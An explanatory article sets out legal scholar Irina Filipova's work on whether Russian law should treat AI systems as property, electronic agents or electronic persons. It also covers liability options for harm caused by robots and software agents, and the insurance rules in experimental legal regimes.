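# Irina Filipova on the legal status of AI systems: object or subject of law

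## Who is Irina Filipova, and how does Russian law classify AI systems today?

Irina Filipova is a Russian legal scholar who writes on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Part of her work is about whether the law should keep treating AI systems as property or give some of them rights and duties. In their 2023 article *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*, Filipova and Vadim Koroteev proposed keeping most systems as property and creating a middle status, the "electronic agent", for some of the rest. An electronic agent would have a few defined rights and duties and would act on someone else's behalf, while a human remained responsible for what it did.

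Filipova is an associate professor in the department of labour and environmental law at Lobachevsky State University in Nizhny Novgorod. In 2023 she also headed a research centre for AI regulation in Central Asia, at Samarkand State University in Uzbekistan. According to Samarkand State University's *Participation in research summer schools on artificial intelligence and law*, she still held that post in July 2024 and was running an EU-funded project there on the European approach to AI regulation.

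Filipova's course on the legal regulation of AI entered the master's programme in Nizhny Novgorod in 2020, a year before the Higher School of Economics in Moscow started a similar one. Her textbook for the course, *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"), came out in 2020, with a second edition in 2022 and a third in 2025. Samarkand State University has published the second and third editions in Uzbek. An online version of the course drew about 2,700 people between 2021 and 2023, of whom more than 1,250 earned a certificate. The textbook mostly surveys what other scholars think about open questions, often without choosing between them, so a view that appears in it is not necessarily Filipova's.

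Filipova was writing on AI regulation by 2018, took up neurotechnology in 2021 and AI in environmental law in 2023, and has written a monograph on digitalisation and labour law. Her article with Koroteev matters most for the question of legal status. It came out in June 2023 in the *Journal of Digital Technologies and Law*. Koroteev was then a fourth-year law student at Filipova's university, and Filipova was the journal's deputy editor-in-chief. They disclose her editorial post and state that the article went through review on the usual terms.

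Filipova and Koroteev's article is titled *Будущее искусственного интеллекта: объект или субъект права?*, literally "The future of artificial intelligence: object or subject of law?" The journal's English title is "Future of the Artificial Intelligence: Object of Law or Legal Personality?" The Russian title is more exact because it contrasts two kinds of legal status, rather than a status and a capacity as the English does.

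### Objects, subjects and legal personality

A subject of law is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, and this capacity is called legal personality. An object of law is what those rights are about, such as a thing, a sum of money or a copyrighted novel, and it has no rights or duties itself.

A warehouse robot is an object of law. Its owner can sell it, rent it out or scrap it, and if it injures a worker, the worker sues a person or a company, not the robot. A company that owns the robot is a subject of law, so it can have its own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Lawyers call this a legal fiction because the law treats an organisation as if it were a person. A company acquires this status when the state registers it.

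A child is a subject of law from birth, without registration. A newborn can inherit a flat, although an adult will have to sign the papers for years. The law therefore distinguishes holding rights from being able to exercise them alone, which allows for the intermediate statuses that some lawyers now propose for AI.

### What kind of property is an AI system?

Filipova and Koroteev treat it as certain that AI systems currently have no legal personality in Russia or any other national legal system, and that under present law a system is someone's property however advanced it becomes. It is harder to settle what kind of property it is. Article 128 of the Russian Civil Code lists the objects of civil rights, such as things, other property (including property rights), protected results of intellectual activity and intangible goods. The list doesn't mention AI systems, so lawyers have to fit them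 into an existing category.

How well the current classification fits an AI system depends on whether the system has a body. In *Artificial intelligence, robot and neurotechnologies* (2024), Filipova divides AI systems into cyberphysical ones, which have a physical shell, and virtual ones, which exist as software and run on other people's hardware. She also separates AI from robotics. Many AI systems are not robots, and a robot that only repeats a fixed program or adjusts a routine task to changing conditions is not an AI system. By her account, elements of AI appear only in the third generation of automatic robots, which can handle a widening range of tasks, including some creative ones.

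Under the Civil Code, a robot with AI is a thing. Filipova and Koroteev rely here on Semyon Somenkov, a civil lawyer in Moscow, who found in *Искусственный интеллект* (2019) ("Artificial Intelligence") that the legislation contained no special rules for such things and no limits on buying and selling them. Filipova and Koroteev add that a robot resembles an indivisible thing under Article 133, which is one that cannot be divided without destroying it or changing its purpose. They reason that a robot without its software no longer serves its original purpose.

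That works for a machine that carries its software inside it, but less well for one controlled from a remote server, where the owner of the body may replace one AI system with another without losing anything. Filipova herself expects virtual systems to take control of weaker cyberphysical ones. The "mind" and the body are then already separate and may have different owners.

Virtual systems are harder to classify. Filipova and Koroteev start from the view that these systems need the status of computer programs, because Article 1259 of the Code protects programs in the same way as literary works. But Article 1261 defines a program as a set of data and commands for making a computer function, and they conclude that an AI system is more than that. They base this on the definition of AI in Federal Law 123-FZ of 24 April 2020, which set up an experimental legal regime for AI in Moscow.

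Under that law, AI is a "complex of technological solutions" that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without an algorithm set in advance. On specific tasks, its results must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Besides software, the complex includes information and communication infrastructure and the processes and services for handling data and finding solutions.

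If an AI system is more than a program, it needs another legal category, and Filipova and Koroteev take one from a 2021 book by L. Yu. Vasilevskaya, E. B. Poduzova and F. A. Tasalov. They would treat the system as a complex object of intellectual property under Article 1240. The Code uses this category for products that combine several protected works. In a film, the usual example, the script, music and camerawork each have their own creators, and the producer who organised the whole needs the right to use all of it. An AI system also has parts made by different people.

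One weakness in this reasoning is that it relies on a definition parliament wrote for a local experiment. In the 2024 article, Filipova writes that if a definition should be clear and explain what a thing is, this one is hardly the best available, and she prefers the wording of the EU's draft AI regulation. The 2023 article argues that AI systems are not just software, but then cites a 2018 European Commission paper that classifies some of them as just software. It adds that the hardware problem disappears for virtual systems, but does not say whether such a system then counts as a program again.

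By 2025 Filipova was also reporting an objection to the simpler half of the scheme. Vasilevskaya, who published an English-language article on the civil-law classification of AI in *Legal Issues in the Digital Age* (2023), thinks it wrong to equate AI with the object that carries it. In her view, calling AI "a thing with the function of artificial intelligence", as Somenkov had, confuses the rules for things with the rules for intellectual property. The objection matters in practice because a person who buys a robot acquires the machine but not the copyright in its software.

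Lawmakers can still write special rules for AI systems while treating them as property. V. V. Arkhipov and V. B. Naumov proposed in 2017 that the law should recognise advanced systems as a special kind of property, "property capable of autonomous actions", and regulate them in detail. Filipova and Koroteev call the proposal rational. They also support treating advanced systems as a source of increased danger, the Russian category for hazardous objects and activities, but not every smartphone app with some AI in it.

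In the textbook, Filipova lists the option of treating AI systems like animals, which are property in law but act on their own. This is close to Arkhipov and Naumov's idea. She notes the drawback that the existing rules are mainly about pets, which are not supposed to hurt anyone in ordinary circumstances.

### Harm and authorship

Filipova and Koroteev look beyond property because object status leaves very few options on two questions that will grow in importance: who should be liable when an increasingly autonomous system causes harm, and who should own the rights to creative works when the human contribution has shrunk to almost nothing. At present, the only available answers are a producer, an owner or a user, and they think a change in legislation is only a matter of time.

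Filipova limits the authorship question to works that an AI system produced by itself, leaving aside those in which AI served as a tool or a human being contributed a share. Article 1257 of the Civil Code defines the author as the citizen whose creative labour produced the work, and Somenkov concluded that neither the developer nor the operator of an AI system qualifies. In the textbook, Filipova reviews the alternatives scholars have suggested. If the work has no author, it falls into the public domain and companies lose part of their reason to invest. Making the developer the author is illogical, she writes, because the result was never part of the developer's design. Joint authorship of developer and user has the same problem, and the user has an interest in denying that the program played any creative part. Making the AI system the author, either outright or by analogy with an employee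 who creates works for an employer, reopens the dispute over whether it can be a subject of law. Some scholars prefer a related right, which is narrower than copyright. E. P. Sesitsky proposes recognising exclusive rights without any author and giving them first to the system's owner, or to the lessee if the owner has rented it out. Filipova does not choose among these options, but she observes that courts are already deciding such cases. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen, China, ruled for the technology company Tencent after another firm had copied a financial report written by Tencent's Dreamwriter system, finding that the report met the requirements for copyright protection. Both that ruling and Sesitsky's proposal are compatible with treating the AI system as property, so authorship gives less support to a new legal status than the 2023 article suggests.

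### Has recent legislation changed the position?

In the textbook, which covers the law up to the beginning of 2025, Filipova says, as she did in 2023, that AI systems have no legal personality and are objects of civil rights. The main development since then is a federal law to support the development of AI technologies. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the bill at first reading on 7 July 2026, as *Vedomosti* reported in *Госдума одобрила в первом чтении законопроект о развитии технологий ИИ* (2026), and passed it in the remaining votes by 9 July. Tatyana Melnikova (2026) wrote that day in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать* that the law would take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027, if the upper house approved it and the president signed it.

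The law is narrower than its name suggests. According to BFM.ru's *«Многие опасения бизнеса были услышаны»* (2026), its drafters had by June softened the text and focused it on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other software. The first-reading version of the bill, summarised in mskagency.ru's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*, sets out definitions, principles, the powers of state bodies and state support for "sovereign" and "national" models. None of these provisions gives an AI system rights or duties of its own.

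The bill's definitions do bear on the classification problem, however. The bill keeps the 2020 description of AI as a complex of technological solutions, except that the results may now be comparable to or exceed those of human intellectual work. But it defines a large foundation model as a computer program, or component parts of one, with at least a billion parameters and a wide range of uses. If the final text kept that wording, the model at the core of a virtual AI system is classed as a program, a category Filipova and Koroteev thought too narrow for the whole system. Their case for a complex object would then apply to the complete product, with its data, services and infrastructure, and both the product and the model inside it would still be objects of law.

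## Which kinds of legal personality does Filipova consider, and which does she accept?

Filipova and Koroteev sort the proposals for making AI systems subjects of law into three models. The individual model would give an AI system a status close to a human's. The collective model would treat it much like a company, and the gradient model would grant it a limited set of rights and duties for certain purposes only. They reject individual personality as unrealistic and think collective personality has some potential but conflicts with legal tradition. Their own proposal, the electronic agent, is based on the gradient model.

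Supporters of legal personality for AI have in mind only robots with AI and generative models that are approaching strong AI, Filipova's term for AI with abilities comparable to human intelligence across tasks. They don't include simple electronic assistants with a narrow set of functions. The term "electronic person" can mislead, because supporters of quite different models of legal personality all use it.

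### Individual personality

Supporters of individual personality want the law to recognise that AI systems have interests of their own. They expect AI to reach the level of human cognition, they observe that robots increasingly resemble people, and they want to protect AI systems from possible suffering. Filipova and Koroteev find these grounds speculative and subjective. They point out that developers build humanlike robots because people feel comfortable around them, while a courier robot may have several legs to spread the weight of its load.

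The Russian Constitution does not define a person, so in theory it could be read broadly to include anything with sufficiently developed cognitive abilities. A. V. Nechkin, who wrote about the constitutional status of AI in 2020, explained the logic: human beings differ from other living things in their highly developed intellect, and a machine might come to have that too.

Even these supporters do not ask for the full rights of a citizen. A right to life makes no sense for something that is not biologically alive, and an AI system's rights would rank below those of humans. The proposed rights include freedom of speech and creativity, a right to learn, copyright, limited property rights and access to electricity. The English translation also lists a right to privacy, but the Russian original has *неприкосновенность*, or inviolability, which the authors explain as protection of the system's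 code from arbitrary interference. The duties would start with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would harm someone, and must otherwise protect itself.

Filipova and Koroteev argue that consciousness is a bad criterion for legal personality. Roman slaves were conscious but had none, and the law restricts the personality of children, who are conscious too. Yet a patient in a coma keeps full legal personality without showing any consciousness. Filipova and Koroteev warn that a state could arbitrarily strip citizens of their status if the law adopted consciousness as its test.

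The child is the weakest of these examples, because a child is a subject of law from birth. The warning about citizens also assumes that the state would apply the consciousness test to people. A statute could keep recognizing humans as subjects of law from birth and apply the test only to machines. Part of the objection would remain, because nobody knows how to establish consciousness in a machine, and that is a serious problem for a court.

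Their next objection concerns the will. They argue that an AI system acts on a program written in advance, whereas a legally significant decision must rest on a person's own moral choice. Any attitudes or desires the system displays come from human ones, so for now it can make only "quasi-autonomous decisions".

Finally, Filipova and Koroteev argue that individual personality would upset the international consensus on natural rights and a legal order that people have built around human abilities and interests since Roman times. They note that supporters reply that the law has already extended recognition to groups of people it once discriminated against. They add that these supporters usually write only about robots, although strong AI could just as well exist purely as software.

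### Collective personality

The collective model is attractive mainly because a company needs no consciousness to be a subject of law. Lawmakers could apply the same legal fiction to AI systems and create a new category of legal persons for them, without deciding whether a machine can reason or make moral choices. Filipova and Koroteev report that the idea has considerable support among lawyers who accept some form of legal personality for AI.

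An AI system would acquire its status by being entered in a state register, as a company does. The register would let the authorities supervise these systems, for example for tax purposes, and let anyone check a system before doing business with it. Companies also have fewer rights than human beings, so the model would not give AI systems freedom of speech or the other rights listed above.

Filipova and Koroteev, however, argue that the analogy between AI systems and companies fails because people decide on every legally significant act of a company, and their will fully controls the company's will. An AI system may make decisions without any human involvement after its creation.

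They also point out that AI systems lack the organisational unity that the law requires of legal persons, and that existing company law would restrict them so much that it would hold back innovation. Those two objections are weaker, because supporters of the model want to return to a broader idea from Roman law, in which a legal person is any non-human construct to which the law gives rights and duties. They don't propose to fit AI systems into the present definition in Article 48 of the Civil Code, which describes an organisation with separate property.

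### Gradient personality and the electronic person

The term "gradient" comes from D. M. Mocanu of the University of Leuven, who used it in 2021 for a limited or partial legal capacity. Lawmakers would put together a set of rights and duties with a minimum threshold, and recognise it only for certain purposes. Filipova and Koroteev place two proposals under this heading, the electronic person and the electronic agent. Supporters of both accept that nothing in the nature of today's AI systems obliges the law to treat them as subjects, but argue that giving a system particular rights and duties would be useful in particular situations.

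The best-known version of the electronic person comes from the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil-law rules for robotics, which raised the possibility of this status for complex robots that can make decisions independently. Filipova explains in her 2025 textbook that supporters wanted to be able to hold the robot itself liable for damage. The resolution covered only robots, which Filipova and Koroteev call a defect and say the Parliament corrected in its 2020 resolutions.

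The main Russian author on the subject is P. M. Morkhat, a judge who wrote the country's first higher doctoral dissertation on law and AI. Morkhat defines an electronic person as a legal construct, partly a fiction like a company, that expresses the specific legal personality of an AI system. That personality would vary with the system's purpose and capabilities, so a medical system and a trading system could have quite different rights.

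In the model Filipova and Koroteev describe, the state would keep a register of electronic persons and could license some types according to what they do. Each would have what Russian lawyers call special legal capacity, meaning it could act only within a defined field, like a state-owned unitary enterprise. E. V. Vavilin adds that a new system would start out as its developers' intellectual property and become a subject of law only after certification and registration. A precise list of powers would help the state and the owner notice when a system that keeps learning has gone beyond its program.

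Filipova and Koroteev see the advantage of such detailed rules, which would define an AI system's legal relations with its developer, its owner and third parties. But they think the reform would deeply affect constitutional and civil law, and they share the concern of Joanna Bryson and colleagues that new legal persons may gain rights at the expense of existing ones. They argue that the legal personality of people, companies and states took centuries to develop, and that lawmakers could not realistically work out all the consequences of adding another kind.

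### The electronic agent and the Grishin draft

An electronic agent would have a more modest status. The idea comes from online trade, where software already deals with customers and suppliers and may bring about contracts that bind its owner. Filipova and Koroteev call this status a compromise, because an AI system would receive some socially significant rights and duties without becoming a full subject of law. They describe such a system as a quasi-subject, in S. E. Channov's sense of something that officials or scholars recognise as having individual elements of legal personality, although it cannot have the full status.

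The version they describe, which again draws on Morkhat, resembles agency. Whoever creates or registers the system concludes a "factual unilateral agency agreement" with it and gives it certain powers. The system can then perform legal acts on behalf of that person (the principal). This is awkward because an agreement normally needs two parties, and the system cannot be a party until it has some legal status. It would be simpler to think of the principal as issuing something like a power of attorney.

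In 2016, Dmitry Grishin, founder of the investment fund Grishin Robotics and chairman of the board of the internet company Mail.Ru Group, presented a draft Russian law on robotics. The draft, which never became law, would have amended the Civil Code and divided robots into two classes. Ordinary robots would have been a special form of property, to which the rules on animals might apply by analogy. Robot-agents would have been participants in civil-law relations with a special legal personality.

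Under Grishin's proposal, a robot would have counted as a robot-agent if its owner chose that status for it and its design made it suitable for taking part in transactions. It would have had separate property, been liable for its own obligations, acquired rights in its own name and, in cases set by law, appeared in civil proceedings. Filipova and Koroteev regard the separate property as the most problematic part. Grishin's robot-agent looks more like a small company than like the electronic agent they propose, because it has its own property and liability.

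The draft also excluded software unless it was part of a self-contained device intended for autonomous action. A program running on a remote server could therefore fall outside the rules even if it chose its own actions and evaluated their consequences without full human control. This was already a large gap at the time, and Filipova and Koroteev close it by letting virtual systems qualify.

### What do Filipova and Koroteev propose?

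In one paragraph of their conclusions, Filipova and Koroteev propose, as one possible optimal solution, that parliament add AI systems to the list of objects of civil rights. Within that group, the law would treat some systems purely as objects and others as electronic agents, which are quasi-subjects, depending on functional differences between the systems. Both robots and virtual systems could be electronic agents. An agent would have certain rights and could perform some legal duties, but a human being would bear final responsibility for its actions. Filipova and Koroteev conclude that recognising electronic persons would be premature, at least until strong AI emerges.

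They do not list the agent's rights and duties or say which functions would turn an object into an agent. A system that negotiates prices but leaves final approval to an employee might count as either. They also do not explain how an agent can be both on the list of objects and a quasi-subject. Presumably someone would own it, like any other property, and its legal capacity would cover only the acts it performs for its principal.

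### Can the arguments about autonomy be reconciled?

Filipova and Koroteev make opposite claims about the autonomy of AI systems. They argue against individual personality by saying that this autonomy is incomplete and that the systems' decisions go back to people, but they argue against collective personality by saying that the systems can decide without people. They also say that growing autonomy is why the present rules for objects will not last.

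Most of this is consistent if one separates having a will from acting without supervision. Suppose a purchasing system orders a thousand filters from a supplier its owner has never heard of. No human chose that supplier, and if Filipova and Koroteev are right about moral choice, the system didn't either, in the sense that matters to them. Somebody still has to pay for the order, so the law needs a rule, and the agency model attributes the order to the owner. Gennady Uvarkin (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, likewise separates a person's autonomy from a machine's, and expects that the law will not recognise algorithmic systems as subjects.

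Filipova and Koroteev do not draw this distinction themselves. In both places they describe autonomy as the ability to take decisions without human interference. They would also have to drop their claim, made when rejecting individual personality, that AI systems act on a program written in advance. It conflicts with an earlier passage in the article, where they support treating advanced systems as a source of increased danger because such systems can take decisions that differ from the original program. The earlier statement better describes a system that learns, and it agrees with the 2020 statutory definition of AI that they rely on, which includes finding solutions without a preset algorithm.

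Separating will from supervision also weakens their case against the collective model. If the law can treat an order that no human chose as the owner's, it can also treat it as a registered entity's. The remaining argument for the electronic agent is that a human stays responsible, which concerns liability rather than the nature of AI.

### When would AI count as strong?

The condition for reconsidering electronic persons is hard to apply because the article gives no legal test for strong AI. Filipova and Koroteev describe strong AI as having abilities comparable to human intelligence and handling a similar or wider range of tasks. They do not say which tasks count, who would measure the result or what evidence a court could use.

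By late 2026 AI agents had made the question less remote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it has grown rapidly since. The 2023 definition doesn't settle whether these results show that strong AI is arriving. A lawyer could cite them as evidence that it is, and an opponent could reply that they mostly concern software.

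Filipova and Koroteev also write that strong AI, unlike weak AI, will possess consciousness, so their threshold for electronic persons includes the criterion they reject when they discuss individual personality. They could drop consciousness and rely on abilities alone, which can at least be measured, or keep it and accept that consciousness matters to legal status. The second option is closer to the view of Vladislav Gruzdev (2025), who thinks that AI could acquire a capacity for will, and so become a subject of law, only if someone created an analogue of human consciousness.

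### Has Filipova's view moved?

In *Intelligent Robots, Cyborgs, Genetically Enhanced Individuals, Chimeras* (2024), which she wrote alone, Filipova still opposes full legal personality for robots. She and Koroteev had stressed in 2023 what AI systems lack, but here she is more worried about what robots may be able to do. If a robot with strong AI stays an object of law, she writes, it will be unable to perform some functions in place of a human being. If it becomes a subject, society may lose its focus on human beings because of the robot's intellectual superiority. She concludes that robots cannot have legal personality as long as the law puts people first, because granting it would be against people's interests.

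In 2023, Filipova treated the arrival of strong AI as the earliest point at which lawmakers might reconsider electronic persons. In 2024, she also argues that strong AI makes recognition dangerous. She thinks society could either program robots to develop only up to a certain limit or accept that it will no longer centre on human beings. She doesn't choose between these options, but notes that a limit would not remove the risk of an attacker using weak AI as a tool.

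Filipova remains open to partial status, especially for software. The 2024 article covers "virtual personalities", autonomous AI characters that are not tied to any living person and have cognitive abilities at least equal to a human's. She thinks the law could recognise them as quasi-subjects even though they have no body. If they need a minimum of rights and duties to replace people in various processes, she thinks the law will very probably grant these over time. This is a forecast, whereas the electronic agent of 2023 was a recommendation.

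Filipova also reports, without adopting it, V. Abrosimov's list of rights for robots. It includes a right to "have an opinion" and a right to make mistakes, on the ground that nobody knows how to write error-free software. She does question one common argument against AI personality, that these systems lack self-awareness. Citing a 2024 report on AI welfare by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, she writes that AI systems with their own interests are no longer only a matter for science fiction or the distant future.

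The 2025 textbook is more neutral. Filipova lists four ways in which civil law could treat AI systems: as a source of increased danger, as a special kind of property similar to animals, as electronic persons with rules like those for companies, or as electronic agents with limited capacity. She again calls the electronic agent a compromise but does not recommend it. Because she is surveying opinions here, this is weak evidence that she has given up the proposal. The list does simplify the 2023 scheme, because the comparison with companies, which used to define the collective model, is now part of the electronic person.

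The textbook also describes what a constitution would have to contain if the law ever recognised highly developed AI as a subject. The duties would again begin with Asimov's laws. The rights would include protection of the system's body and code, energy, access to information, self-improvement and copying itself digitally. Filipova presents these as consequences of recognition but does not argue for recognition. Some of these rights conflict with limits that other authors want in the constitution, such as a maximum life cycle for an AI system and a rule that it may occupy only one physical body at a time. Opponents reply that such limits would amount to a right to destroy the system, which is ethically doubtful if it could otherwise exist for ever.

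## Who would answer for harm caused by an AI system?

In her textbook, Filipova traces the debate about legal personality for AI to liability. An autonomous robot may injure someone by doing something that its manufacturer, programmer and owner neither chose nor could have predicted. No person is then clearly at fault, which lawyers call a "responsibility gap". If the robot were a subject of law, the victim could at least sue it.

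Liability is the most practical reason for a new legal status for AI systems, and the easiest to test, but the debate probably has other origins too. Filipova and Koroteev trace it to a 1988 paper by McNally and Inayatullah, *The Rights of Robots*, whose title suggests a different concern.

The gap exists only where liability depends on fault, as it generally does in Russia. Under Article 1064 of the Civil Code, people who cause harm do not have to pay for it if they prove they were not at fault. But the Code makes an exception for dangerous activities, and that exception may cover many accidents with robots.

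### Sources of increased danger

Under Article 1079, whoever holds a source of increased danger, such as a car, must pay for the harm it causes, even if they did nothing wrong. The holder is not liable if they prove that force majeure caused the harm or that the victim intended it. In 2010 the Supreme Court defined such a source as any activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. The definition also covers using, transporting or storing objects with the same properties.

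This category has no closed list. V. A. Laptev, a specialist in business law, points out in *Понятие искусственного интеллекта и юридическая ответственность за его работу* (2019) ("The Concept of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Responsibility for Its Work") that courts decide case by case what belongs to it. He thinks that intelligent robots and intelligent software obviously belong, and that Russian law therefore already has the rules it needs.

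Laptev defines the holder as the owner or anyone else who lawfully possesses the system, but not an employee who works with it. If someone steals the robot, the thief is liable, and so may be a holder whose carelessness made the theft possible. The maker is next in line for liability, because the holder often cannot influence or predict what the system does. Under Articles 1095 and 1096, a victim can claim from either the seller or the manufacturer for a defect or for inadequate information about the product, without proving fault or having a contract with them.

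Filipova and Koroteev cite Laptev on the court's discretion but would apply the regime only to advanced systems. However, how advanced a system is is a poor measure of its danger. A sophisticated chess program may never hurt anyone, while a heavy robot with simple navigation can break a pedestrian's leg. The Supreme Court's definition works better in both cases because it is based on how likely harm is. Dmitriy Kazantsev (2025), in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also concludes that only some AI systems qualify. He quotes the lawyers O. A. Izhaev and D. L. Kuteinikov, who note that AI systems range from robot vacuum cleaners to military drones.

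Zenin, Yapryntsev and Ivanova (2024) raise a different objection in *Category of "Legal Responsibility" in the Context of Its Application to Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They argue that the safety of a self-learning system depends more on its developer than on its owner, so making the owner pay will not make the system any safer. This is only partly right, because an owner who can't change the software still decides which robot to buy, how many to use and whether to send them down a crowded street. The victim also needs compensation, regardless of who can best prevent the next accident.

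### Five ways to allocate the loss

Suppose a delivery company's robot turns sharply on a pavement and knocks down a pedestrian, who loses 600,000 roubles in wages and medical costs. Nobody at the company did anything wrong. Filipova lists five options for such cases, and they lead to very different results.

If the owner always pays, the delivery company owes the pedestrian 600,000 roubles. Current law gives a similar result if the court treats the robot as a source of increased danger. The pedestrian has to show that the robot caused the injury, but not why it turned. The company can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

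An insurance fund could pay instead. Filipova describes this as a partial release from liability, because the owner must contribute to the fund in any case and may be liable even without fault. If the owners of 10,000 robots each paid in 1,000 roubles a year, the fund would collect 10 million roubles, enough for sixteen injuries like this one. She does not say who would cover the difference if a year's claims exceeded the fund, or whether the fund could recover money from a careless owner.

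If the law treats the robot's act as force majeure, the pedestrian bears the whole loss. Article 1079 already excuses the holder for force majeure, so a court willing to compare a robot's turn to an earthquake could reach this result without a new statute. Kazantsev rejects the comparison. He argues that people can influence a system they do not fully understand, just as most drivers know little about how their cars work and still answer for how they drive. He also warns that criminals could use AI without fear of punishment.

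Liability could also depend on what caused the accident. The manufacturer would pay if a sensor was badly placed, and the developer would pay if the navigation software failed. If the robot had learned to make the turn, the person who contributed most to its training would pay. Suppose the developer trained the robot for two years, and it then learned the sharp turn while the delivery company let it train on the company's routes for six months. The developer contributed more training, but the training on the company's routes led to the accident. Filipova gives no way to measure the contributions, and the pedestrian would have to wait while expert witnesses argued about them.

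Finally, the robot itself could be liable. It would owe the pedestrian 600,000 roubles but have no money to pay. A court might order its sale, but if it sold for 200,000 roubles, the pedestrian would still be 400,000 short. The owner would lose the robot, so in practice the owner would be liable up to its resale value.

Filipova reports that most lawyers still favour making the owner pay, but that support for the insurance option is growing. She gives no figures and does not state her own preference. To explain the change, she quotes Guerra, Parisi and Pi, who argued in 2021 that a robot differs from an ordinary tool because people have less reason to intervene as the robot's decisions improve. The two options can easily be combined, as they are for Russian motorists, who are liable for the harm their cars cause and must also carry insurance.

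### Insurance in experimental legal regimes

Lawmakers have already required insurance for some AI projects. Companies can test new technology, such as driverless vehicles, under temporary sets of special rules called experimental legal regimes. Federal Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024, which took effect in January 2025, requires each regime's programme to include provisions on liability insurance for participating companies and individual entrepreneurs, according to the official notice *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима* ("Insurance of Risks Required in Experimental Legal Regimes").

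The amendments also widened the range of people who may be liable for harm during a test. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*, they provide for ways to trace those responsible for AI incidents and for a commission to deal with harm caused by AI. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence*, call compulsory insurance for such harm "a completely new phenomenon for domestic law".

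These rules cover only participants in an experiment. If the delivery company were one of them, its insurer could pay the pedestrian. Otherwise the general rules of the Civil Code would apply. Even within the experiments there are gaps. Filipova quotes I. I. Litvin, who remarked in 2024 that nobody had settled administrative liability, such as fines, in the regime for driverless transport services. Still, the amendments show that the law can identify responsible people and have them insured without giving AI systems a new status.

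### Whom should a court look at first?

Kazantsev thinks no single rule can cover every AI system. If the owner were always liable, he writes, nobody would want to buy such systems, and if the developer were always liable, few people would develop them. This is probably an exaggeration, since people buy cars and companies make them under strict liability rules, though insurance is a large part of why they do.

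One proposed solution is a table that sorts AI systems into seven categories by risk and lists seven possible defendants in order for each category. A court would consider in turn whether each defendant had acted intentionally or carelessly. It would impose liability without fault only if it could not establish that anyone was at fault.

For a system that can endanger life or health, such as the delivery robot, whoever commissioned the system would answer first, followed by the developer and then the owner. For a medium-risk system that can disrupt business transactions, the owner would come first and the user second. For a low-risk system, the user would come first. Regulators are also included at every risk level, and for medium-risk systems they rank ahead of the developer.

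The order makes some sense, because the people who design a dangerous system can do the most to make it safe. But Kazantsev does not explain the individual rankings, and he accepts that the table is complicated. The pedestrian might be worse off than under Article 1079, which gives an injured person one obvious defendant and does not require a search for fault. A court could avoid this by making the holder pay at once and using Kazantsev's order to decide who reimburses the holder.

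Zenin, Yapryntsev and Ivanova give a shorter list of who could be liable: the developer, the user or, if strong AI appears, the system itself. A fraudster who uses a deepfake is liable as its user. A developer is liable if carelessness left a serious flaw in a medical system that then leaked patients' records. They think nobody can be liable if a recruitment system learns stereotypes from the internet and removes women from a list of candidates, because the developer did not intend this and the employer did not ask for it. They write that responsibility would logically fall on the millions of people whose posts supplied the stereotypes, but the law cannot work like that.

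This is a better example of the responsibility gap than a robot accident, because recruitment software hardly counts as a source of increased danger. But they stop looking for a responsible party too early. They accept that a developer can be liable for carelessness, and an employer can be careless too, for example by letting software reject applicants without ever checking whether any women remain. The gap remains only when an employer tested the system properly and still could not have found the problem.

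### When a software agent signs a bad contract

The electronic agent that Filipova and Koroteev propose is mainly meant for transactions, so a bad contract is a better test of it than an accident on a pavement. Suppose a furniture maker uses a software agent to buy timber, and the agent signs a contract for 1.8 million roubles when the timber is worth only 1 million. Nobody is injured, and Article 1079 is no help.

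At present the software is property, so only the furniture maker and the supplier can be parties to the contract. The furniture maker can say that nobody there agreed to the price. The supplier can reply that the furniture maker chose to use the software and must accept what it does. The supplier probably has the better argument, but a court would have to treat the furniture maker's general decision to let the software buy things as consent to the contract.

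Electronic agent status would make it easier to decide who answers for a loss. For example, a register might show that an agent can buy timber for a furniture maker in orders of up to 2 million roubles. If the agent makes a bad deal within that limit and 800,000 roubles are lost, the contract binds the company, which bears the loss as it would if a human buyer had made the mistake.

The result is less clear if the agent agrees to pay 3 million roubles. Under Article 183 of the Civil Code, when human representatives exceed their powers, the contract normally counts as their own unless the principal approves it. If the same rule applied to an electronic agent, the supplier would have a contract with software that has no money. Lawmakers would need a special rule, which could either bind the furniture maker anyway or void the contract. Voiding the contract is fairer if suppliers can check the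 agent's limit in a register before they sign.

Laptev thinks rights and duties under such contracts should pass directly to the principal, since people create robots to serve human interests. He also doubts that agency is a good basis for legal personality, because it is questionable whether a robot has personality at all if it has it only through its connection with someone else. This is much less of a problem for Filipova and Koroteev, who want only a quasi-subject, than for someone who wants robots to become full subjects of law.

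### What would the status add?

If a human always bears final responsibility, electronic agent status does little to help a victim. The pedestrian would claim from a person or company with or without it. Filipova and Koroteev do not say who this should be, so their proposal leaves open most of the choice among Filipova's five options.

Filipova and Koroteev could reply that the status is useful before anything goes wrong. It would define what an agent may do, let other people check those limits in a register, and make the agent's contracts valid within them. These are advantages for a supplier who deals with software every day. But the law can register property too, as it does with cars, and a short rule could say that a contract made by software binds the person who uses it. The case for a separate status depends on whether combining these rules under one name is simpler.

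In her St Petersburg State University dissertation, *The Institute of Legal Responsibility*, Fedoruk (2024) is sceptical about new categories of this kind. She starts by asking who is responsible for the harm and rejects legal personality as the solution. She suggests that all the "quasi-" and "pseudo-" concepts may be unnecessary, and recalls that many lawyers in the 1990s expected the internet to transform how national laws apply, but that it led only to limited changes. She also cites the 2020 edition of Filipova's textbook as an example of teaching material that leaves out responsibility for AI. The 2025 edition covers it.

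### Does an electronic agent need its own assets?

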